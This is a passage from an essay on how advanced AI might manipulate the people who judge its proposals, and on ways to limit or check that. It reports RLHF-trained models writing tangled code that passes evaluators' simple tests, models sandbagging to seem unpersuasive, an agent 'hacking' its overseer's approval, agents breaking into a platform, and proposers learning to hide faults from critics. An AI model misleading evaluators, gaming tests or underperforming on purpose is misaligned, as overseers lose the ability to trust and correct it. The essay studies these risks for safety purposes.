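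The small model had not changed. The gain came from searching through ordinary drafts with a tool that predicted, better than chance, which one would work. This kind of search can take an AI past a human-level limit. But the tool was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was more capable than the small model suggests. The method also added much less to the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

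When the team trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, the models' persuasiveness barely changed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds, seems more effective. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from records of people persuading one another and found that even small models became significantly more persuasive in them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that training methods matter more than model size alone.

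Personalisation made little difference in these studies. In the experiment with 19 models, giving a model information about the listener added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage for GPT-4 messages written for a particular reader over generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The models knew a few demographic facts and perhaps the listener's initial opinion. An assistant that has worked with a judge for a year would know far more, including which kinds of argument that judge tends to accept without much scrutiny, and none of these studies tested anything comparable.

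The number of checkable factual claims a model made mattered most, and accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

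The later study with expert persuaders tested this by limiting the AI's speed and length. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

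This supports Stuart Armstrong's argument that a mind of roughly human ability would gain a great advantage from running on a computer. Without their speed advantage, the models were about as persuasive as the best people the researchers could find. That is still well above the ordinary human level, since the coached debaters moved opinion about twice as far as ordinary participants did.

### Facts that nobody checks

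Persuading people with many facts is rational persuasion if the facts are true and relevant, and a judge should welcome it. In the experiment with 19 models, an automated checker rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

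The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use invented information, it became no more convincing. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model under pressure to make many claims runs out of good ones. For the listener, though, the reason a claim is false hardly matters if it is as convincing as a true one. In the study with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned something from false claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

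A judge reading an AI's proposal faces much the same difficulty. A long proposal may contain hundreds of claims, each of which takes seconds to write and perhaps an hour to check. A judge who checks a few and finds them sound may reasonably feel reassured, but the proposal can still rest on a false claim the judge didn't check.

### When training rewards approval

In the political experiments, the models had instructions to persuade. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without such instructions, using two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read it and run their own tests.

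The important measure is the rate of false approvals, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right. It rose sharply after training in all three set-ups, although correctness barely changed. For the stories, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

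In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its faulty programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts. Evaluators found these programs harder to follow and relied on their own tests instead, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluators' first test. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

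Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the study's code that weaken some of these figures more than others. They corrected the code and re-ran the story task with the general reward model. In their ICLR Blogposts critique, they expect the missing story text to have distorted the other story set-up too. Neither of the two largest increases is therefore a good guide to ordinary training.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problems were cut short there too, and a cap on answer length may have pushed the model towards dense code. But in the LessWrong version of their critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from ten students judging one small model's work.

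In that version, the original researchers also reply that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model, to imitate supervisors who have no time to check an answer against a long document. The study did not explain this, and critics are right that it makes the training less ordinary than it appeared. But such supervisors are the concern when people judge advanced research. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on whether their answers were actually correct misled evaluators far less often.

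This result is a problem for throttling because a developer who measured only how well the model wrote programs would have seen almost no change after training. The model would have stayed under any limit on programming ability, even though the people judging its programs went from accepting three in ten of the faulty ones to accepting nearly half. The two versions of GPT-4o show that the same thing can happen in a commercial product, where a change in training raised persuasiveness more than a large increase in size would have.

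### From changing an opinion to approving a plan

None of this shows an AI getting a harmful plan approved. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for political persuasion, but it would rarely turn firm opposition into approval. It matters most when the judge is already close to approving. If a judge approves plans on reaching 80% confidence, a 13-point shift is enough for one who starts at 70% but not for one who starts at 40%. Some people also move much further than the average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to the various groups of people.

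The fact that the effect fades is less reassuring for a judge than for a voter, because an election campaign needs opinions to last until polling day, while an AI proposer needs the judge's agreement only until the decision is made. If the decision is hard to reverse, doubts six months later won't help much. Fading does offer some protection where approval has to be renewed at intervals.

Another common objection is that the experiments paid people for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get the public to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, and this may well keep AI's influence on elections small. But a judge's job requires reading the proposal and often involves questioning the proposer about it for hours.

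A stronger reason for doubt is that opinions and actions may respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments, compared with a neutral chat. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). Concentrating on information was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions and the least effective of eight for getting signatures.

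An AI's lead over people at changing opinions may therefore be a poor predictor of its lead at getting approvals. The donation experiment suggests that the lead can extend to actions, but at most £1 was at stake. The petition study also found that the gains in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions shifted mostly among those who did not. Many judges resemble the supporters. For example, a manager who commissioned a design and has a deadline to meet already hopes to approve it, and may need little persuasion.

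Real judges also have advantages that the participants lacked. The quiz takers were forbidden to look anything up, and the people discussing policies had little time to do so. Knowledge seems to help somewhat, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Even in the quiz, people rejected Claude's wrong answers slightly more often than they accepted them, and they grew warier after catching it giving a wrong answer. A judge with weeks to work, access to independent tests and colleagues to consult should do better than any of these participants, though how much better is unknown. The advantage would be smallest for proposals beyond the judge's expertise.

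Researchers could settle this question by giving experts a realistic amount of time to assess technical proposals from an AI and from human specialists. Some proposals would have serious flaws known only to the researchers, who would compare how many flawed proposals the experts accepted from each source. The programming task used by Wen and colleagues comes closest. The programs had real faults and the evaluators could run tests, but the evaluators were students with ten minutes for each program, and there were no human-written programs for comparison.

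## How could an AI's ability to manipulate be limited, and what would be lost?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists several ways to control an AI by limiting what it can do. One is stunting, which can mean giving the AI slower processors, less memory, or less information. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes the dilemma that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. Withholding information may also fail because a capable AI may infer a great deal from very little.

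The dilemma is worst if a developer can only raise or lower all of an AI's abilities together. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, hopes that developers can be more selective. His essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes several kinds of "limited AI". A narrow AI might help with alignment research without understanding human psychology well enough to deceive anyone. A short-sighted AI would pursue goals only over the next few hours, and an unambitious one would have goals it could easily satisfy. To make unexpected strategies less likely, a developer could also train an AI to write the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal.

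Only the narrow AI would be unable to manipulate a judge. The others might be able to, but would have less reason or freedom to do it. Karnofsky adds that limited AIs could achieve more as a team. For example, a slow AI could consider hundreds of options for each line of code, and a fast one could learn to imitate its choices. He acknowledges that such a team might also be more dangerous than any of its members, so a developer would have to limit the team as well as each AI.

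### Smaller models and less computation

Using a smaller model is the simplest limit, but it does not target manipulation well. Hackenburg and colleagues studied 19 models and found the clearest link between size and persuasiveness among those given the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points to these models' effect on opinion. Models that companies had trained in their own ways showed no reliable link. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

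Cheng and You found that larger models were significantly more persuasive. However, they tested persuasion on another AI, a small Llama model, and what persuades it may not persuade a person.

A developer can also allow less computation per answer, which gives the AI fewer drafts to compare and less time to plan. But choosing among many drafts made leading commercial models only slightly more persuasive, so banning that would do little to restrain the models that most need restraining. It would also make them worse at difficult research, where they often succeed by trying many approaches.

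### Leaving knowledge out

A more selective method is to remove a subject from a model's training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that would learn biology but not medicine. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects, which their models were too small to learn well. A classifier labelled each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

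The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With the placeholder method, it was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent computing power fell only about thirtyfold. The filtered model scored around chance on questions from two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a similar approach to knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using word searches that take little computing power to screen most documents and a classifier for the doubtful ones.

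Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, is less reliable than filtering it out of the training data. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of further training restored the ability that unlearning was meant to remove. In their own tests, filtering was ten times more resistant to such retraining than a leading unlearning method. These tests imitate an attacker who has a copy of the model, which may not be the main danger if the proposer stays inside a company. But a company keeps training its own models, and if that training rewards judges' approval, it could restore manipulation skills that unlearning had only suppressed.

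Filtering would probably not work as well for manipulation as for medicine. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas people persuade and deceive one another in novels, adverts, court records and ordinary emails. Models can also learn a lot from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, learned basic French from short phrases quoted in them. Even if a filter removed everything about psychology, the model could still persuade people by making many factual claims, which was its most effective method in the political experiments. A proposer needs facts about the subject of its proposal, so those can't be filtered out.

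### Controlling what the proposer sees and submits

A developer could instead leave the AI's abilities alone and withhold information about the judge. A few personal facts added little to persuasion in the political experiments, so hiding them from a proposer would do little harm but also little to prevent manipulation. Withholding what the AI learns about a judge over a long working relationship might help more. The developer could do this by erasing the AI's memory between sessions and assigning judges at random, but the judge would lose an assistant that knows the project. The AI would also still learn something about the judge from each question it had to answer.

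Restricting the form of a proposal seems more promising. In the study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A judge who accepts only written proposals gives the AI fewer chances to adapt its case, but also can't question the AI, which is a good way to find mistakes. Limits on length and speed also look useful, since they were enough to remove the AI's lead over coached debaters.

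The best form for a proposal is one that a judge can check without trusting the proposer. Christiano's employer could accept a chip layout from anyone, because he could test it. A mathematician can ask for a proof in a formal language and use a simple program to check every step. The mathematician must still make sure that the formal statement is the one that matters, but the program will reject a false step however persuasively it is presented.

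Many proposals can't be put into a form that a program can check. For example, no program can check whether a plan for aligning a future AI will work. Partial checks can also be misleading, as they were in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### Removing the incentive

All these methods try to make manipulation harder, whereas Christiano's approval-directed agent, introduced earlier as Arthur, is supposed to have less reason to attempt it. In an online discussion of the design, a critic asked whether Arthur would take over the process that rates him, or corrupt the values of his overseer, Hugh, by showing him an argument. Christiano replied with an example in which Arthur has two options. NULL does nothing, and HACK changes Hugh's mind so that he approves of having been hacked. Hugh's approval might be as follows, using illustrative numbers.

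| | Approval of NULL | Approval of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Hugh | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hacked Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An AI that maximises its reward compares what it would actually receive for each action. It would get 0.8 from a normal Hugh if it chose NULL and 1.0 from a hacked Hugh if it chose HACK, so it chooses HACK.

Arthur makes a different comparison. He doesn't count the change in Hugh as a benefit of hacking. He starts with some probability, p, that Hugh will be a hacked Hugh when he gives his ratings, and uses the same p to evaluate both options:

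- Expected approval of NULL = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8 − 0.7p
- Expected approval of HACK = 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

HACK is the better choice only if 1.6p is more than 0.7, so p must be above about 44%. If Arthur thinks a hack is unlikely, he chooses NULL.

The weakness is that p is partly a prediction about Arthur's own behaviour, so if he is nearly sure that he will or won't hack, his belief makes itself true. Christiano accepted that it was hard to know which belief Arthur would settle on, and he relied more on two other protections. Arthur would choose among actions too small to contain a whole plan for taking control, and Hugh would rate each action as he would have if Arthur had not taken it. Under the second rule, p is zero and NULL wins by 0.8 to 0.1.

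This works best when the hack is something Arthur does, such as breaking into a computer. Hugh can read a description of a break-in and reject it before it happens. A manipulative proposal is harder to handle, because Hugh has to read it to rate it, and reading it may change his mind. Removing the incentive to tamper with Hugh therefore still leaves him exposed to proposals that score well because they mislead him.

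### Testing whether a limit holds

A developer who relies on a limit has to check that it works. Akbulut and colleagues ran the most thorough published tests of manipulation, nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two invented food supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one side. Others discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in others to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone.

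In the policy conversations, when the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained one. Without those instructions, 8.8% did. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed. A developer could therefore reduce the number of obvious tactics without making the model less persuasive.

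The results also depended on the subject and the country. On health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A limit that appears to work in one setting may fail in another, and none of these settings resembled an expert assessing a technical proposal.

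These experiments compared the model with cards, so they can't establish a human level against which to show that an AI is no better than a person at manipulation. Researchers also can't ethically cause people serious harm to test whether an AI could do it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically.

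The AI might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists among the risks it is researching. An AI that wanted more freedom would have a reason to seem unpersuasive, and skill at manipulation might help it do so. A developer can reduce this risk by training a copy of the model to persuade, rewarding each success, and then testing the copy. To keep hiding its ability, the AI would have to resist the training as well. The test would also show how much persuasive ability a little extra training could add.

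Not every company requires such tests. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer called for tests of fine-tuned models, which are models with additional training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025).

### Thresholds in company rules and law

Google DeepMind has the most explicit threshold for manipulation. The company introduced it in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and published the current wording in April 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company describes the threshold as exploratory, sets alert levels below it, and tries to test models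 with the extra tools and computing power that users might add.

When a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable, but only before releasing the model outside the company. It does not have to use a weaker model. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model against other people, so these safeguards need not cover a model that writes research proposals for Google DeepMind's own staff. Separate rules on misalignment, which include a threshold for models that are good at evading oversight, can cover internal use. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

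By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of severe risk and no longer includes persuasion. The company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures suit election propaganda better than a misleading proposal to a colleague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal the big change he was "definitely not okay with", since persuasion was no longer even a research category. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework again in response to its models' growing skill at hacking.

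Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a framework modelled on the code. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. This definition is hard to apply when a judge accepts a subtly flawed proposal, because the harm may appear years later or never be traced to the AI.

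These rules either set a point at which a company has to take precautions or forbid certain uses. None of them requires an AI to be no better than a human at manipulation, so a judge who wanted a human-level proposer would have to ask for a stricter standard.

### What a limit would cost now

When Bostrom wrote about stunting in 2014, the loss of usefulness was hypothetical. As of late 2026, leading AI systems are better than any person at parts of mathematics, and holding them to human level would mean giving up results that people might not reach for decades. This would be especially wasteful because mathematics is one of the fields where a judge needs the limit least, since it hardly matters how clever or persuasive an AI is if a program can check its proof.

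The loss from using a weaker AI is harder to estimate for work that nobody can check. A stronger AI might have a much better plan for making future systems safe, but a judge who can't tell a good plan from a bad one can't say how much better it is. A sensible policy would be to use the strongest AI where checks are reliable and a weaker one where the judge has to rely on the AI's arguments. This is close to Christiano's idea of matching the proposer's ability to the job, except that the choice also depends on how easily the work can be checked.

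Under the policy, developers would apply their best AI systems to capability research and weaker ones to alignment, because capability research often produces a score that anyone can check and much alignment research doesn't. Karnofsky raises the related concern that even limited AIs that are good at alignment research may also be good at building more powerful AI, so the benefit depends on developers giving priority to safety.

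A recent slowdown at OpenAI gives some idea of what restraint involves. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its work after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. Stricter security brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But this slowdown was a response to hacking, and it was a temporary measure to improve safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A lasting limit at human-level ability would mean giving up far more.

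### Restraint and competition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for what he calls capability restraint. He argues that safety research takes time, and that developers need to be able to wait if they can't make the next generation of AI safe in time. Waiting would serve a similar purpose to limiting a single proposer, because it would slow the growth of the capability gap while judges and their tools improve.

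He argues, against the common view, that racing is not always a rival's best choice, and illustrates this with two countries and invented numbers. If your rival is racing to build superintelligence, the risk of human extinction might be 50% if you get there first and 60% if the rival does, so you race. If neither country races, the risk might be only 10%, and racing alone would raise it to 50%. So if you expect the rival to wait, you do better by waiting too. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt.

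Carlsmith also weighs the harm of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and to future generations. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

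Some American politicians want the government to have the power to restrain AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would allow a body in the Commerce Department to make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The body could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

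A limit on how fast an AI's capabilities grow would give judges more time, but it would not stop the AI from eventually becoming much more persuasive than they are. It could also fail to prevent training changes that make a model more persuasive without making it much more capable in general.

The main objection is that competition will defeat any such limit. Karnofsky expects AIs without limits to become more powerful eventually, and *Superintelligence 13* warns that an unconstrained AI may overtake a controlled one as soon as somebody is less careful. Google DeepMind's framework says that some precautions achieve much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and that releasing a risky model adds little danger if rivals offer similar models with few safeguards. That may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, they will all end up only as careful as the least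 careful one.

Regulation can reduce this pressure within one country. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about that, and he thinks restraint between rival countries would be harder. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress would probably slow during a pause, but inspectors can find data centres much more easily than new algorithms. Enforcement could also concentrate power dangerously, or give authoritarian governments time to catch up. He concludes that pauses of a few years may be feasible and that much longer ones are doubtful.

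Competition is a weaker objection when a company throttles its AI only for particular decisions. A company would lose little to its rivals if it used a less capable AI to propose how to test its next model and kept using its strongest AI to write software. Its judges would have less reason to fear manipulation, but they would still have to find the honest mistakes in the weaker AI's proposals.

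## How can AI help a person judge a proposal?

An employer who can't tell whether a clever idea is sound can pay someone equally clever to attack it, as Christiano suggests in his Arbital essay about an employer with brilliant staff. An AI critic has the same job, which is to find and explain what is wrong with a proposal. A judge with a critic's help doesn't have to be as able as the proposer, but does have to understand the objections well enough to decide whether they hold.

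### Two teams

In Christiano's scheme, team A earns a reward if the employer thinks its idea is good, and team B earns one if it convinces him that the idea is bad. Ideally, team B would be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to think. How much longer depends on how much harm a delay or a bad idea could do. Team B should also know everything team A knows and overhear as much of its thinking as possible, which would make it very hard for team A to mislead the employer on purpose. Human teams can't share their thoughts like this, but two AI systems might share an internal state.

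Team B will usually find some fault if its pay depends on it. Christiano therefore allows several rounds in which team A can answer criticisms or change its idea, and he pays team B only for serious flaws. An idea may still be worth accepting even if team B can improve it slightly. Team B might also say that a flaw is too subtle to explain, appeal to the employer's emotions or try to frighten him. If the employer doesn't know what to believe, he can declare a tie, in which case he doesn't use the idea and team B gets no reward.

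After a rejection, the employer hires a new team, A′, to make the next proposal. Otherwise, team A could benefit from the rejection, for example by offering a weak plan first so that its next one looked better. Both teams also have to care much more about winning than about which ideas the employer adopts. If team B wanted a certain idea to succeed, it might criticize that idea less harshly, and team A might then propose it for that reason.

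### Sounding good or surviving criticism

The employer also has to decide what to reward team A for. If he rewards ideas that sound good to him, team A has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, and he may have to reject one plausible plan after another. If he rewards ideas that survive team B's criticism, team A will fix more flaws, but it may also design plans whose flaws team B can't explain to him. Christiano would rather reward ideas for sounding good, if that works. The employer has better reason to trust a plan that survives team B's criticism if nobody designed it to do so.

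Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of which are bad. A judge working alone accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. With a critic's help, the judge accepts 85% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The proposer then learns what the critic misses, and the judge again accepts 30% of the bad ones.

| | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Bad share of those accepted |
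|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Judge with critic | 765 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Judge with critic, after the proposer adapts | 765 | 30 | 3.8% |

At first, the critic cuts the risk that an accepted proposal is bad by nearly two-thirds. After the proposer adapts, the judge is slightly worse off than with no critic, because the critic still leads the judge to reject some good proposals but no longer stops any bad ones the judge would have accepted without it. The judge may also trust accepted proposals more than before because they survived criticism.

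The last row assumes that the proposer only gets better at hiding faults, but it might also fix some. If it turned half of its 100 bad proposals into good ones, and 30% of the other 50 got through, 1.8% of the accepted proposals would be bad, half the rate for the judge alone. A developer who trains a proposer against a critic needs to know how much of the proposer's improvement comes from fixing faults and how much from hiding them. The critic's verdicts can't show this, because a proposal passes whether its faults were fixed or successfully hidden.

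Christiano suggests adding a third team, C, which is better equipped than the other two. Team A could try to make plans that survive team B's scrutiny, and team C would then look for further flaws. Team A's reward would not depend on what team C found, so team A would have no reason to prepare for team C's review. Alternatively, team A could try only to make its plans sound plausible, and team C could coach the employer before he heard each one. Team C would then receive less reward whenever he accepted a plan that team B later showed to be bad.

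Using team C as a final check is like testing a machine learning model on data it wasn't trained on, and it has the same weakness. If the developer retrains the proposer every time team C catches something, the proposer can gradually also learn what team C misses.

### Help before and during the decision

In *In defense of maximization*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggests that AI systems about as capable as the proposer could help the overseer evaluate an action. They could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections and correct mistakes in the overseer's reasoning. The overseer could also moderate a debate between two AI systems with rival proposals, instead of rating a single proposal in isolation.

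Some problems have to be fixed before an AI submits a proposal. For example, if opening a proposal lets it take over the overseer's computer, a critic who objects afterwards is too late. Christiano suggests having AI systems slightly weaker than the one submitting proposals search the approval process for such problems and fix them in advance. Weaker systems suit this job partly because developers will usually have them first, and so will have had time to learn how far to trust them.

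AI systems can also help a judge design tests. The employer could hold back team A's reward until he has seen its idea in action, and team B could suggest tests for faults he wouldn't have thought to look for. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, faulty programs often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. A critic that had studied the code could suggest the inputs most likely to break it, and the evaluator could run them without trusting the critic's reasoning. This only works for faults that a test can expose, so it wouldn't solve the employer's problem of an AI that behaves well only while he is watching.

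Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes uses the term "AI checks and balances" for having AI systems check one another. He borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who also writes about the risks of AI, in which an eight-year-old inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't assess the candidates, but could get them to evaluate one another and then check only basic facts. Similarly, some AI systems could critique others' plans, audit their behaviour at random or look inside them for signs of dangerous aims. The system being audited may have an incentive to find any answer that people rate highly, while the auditor would have an incentive to find good arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading.

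### Debate

In Christiano's scheme, one side always proposes and the other always attacks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give both sides the same job. Their game has two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and works as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question, such as which of several plans to choose.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
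4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

After training, a user can simply take the answer from step 2, without holding a debate every time.

The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a lie fit with everything else the judge can find out, so an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't, and that each may reveal a single pixel. Bob says the photograph shows a dog. Alice points to a small area and says it is the cat's green eye. To explain the green, Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show above or below that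 area. The dispute narrows until she can reveal a pixel that doesn't fit Bob's story.

Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, the judge may favour Bali until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob may then change the judge's mind again by mentioning an express passport service. They never list all the advantages of both places, but if each debater chooses its best argument at every turn, the result is evidence about how the other arguments would have gone. A single game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening position in much the same way.

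This can save the judge an enormous amount of work. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob disagrees. The judge can't count them, so Alice has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is also wrong, and Bob says which. They then divide that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up to Alice's total for that range, and then check whether the last number is prime.

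Irving and colleagues describe the general result using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge who can check one adviser's solutions can settle problems in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins from any position in Go when the number of moves is limited. The result assumes that the judge is a reliable algorithm and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

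The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. A developer can arrange this by using the same model for both. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's earlier internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though perhaps not to refute.

When Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters, they had to add further rules. *Debate update* describes debaters who made a vague statement early on and later gave it whichever meaning suited them. The remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

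Another rule discourages overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule based on the logarithms of the stated probabilities. Under this rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one if the claim is true and about 5.3 points less if it is false, so the honest debater does better on average.

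None of these rules corrects the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a sound argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out that judges' random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors will teach the debaters something false. They suggest choosing judges more carefully, giving them better tools, or letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong.

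A debate can do harm even if the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something other than the question being debated.

### Shared blind spots

A critic helps only if it finds faults that the judge would have missed. In the invented example, the judge alone misses 30 of the 100 bad proposals. Suppose a critic finds the fault in two-thirds of bad proposals. If it does equally well on the ones the judge misses, it will catch 20 of those 30, and 10 will get through. But if it finds only faults that the judge would have found anyway, all 30 will still get through.

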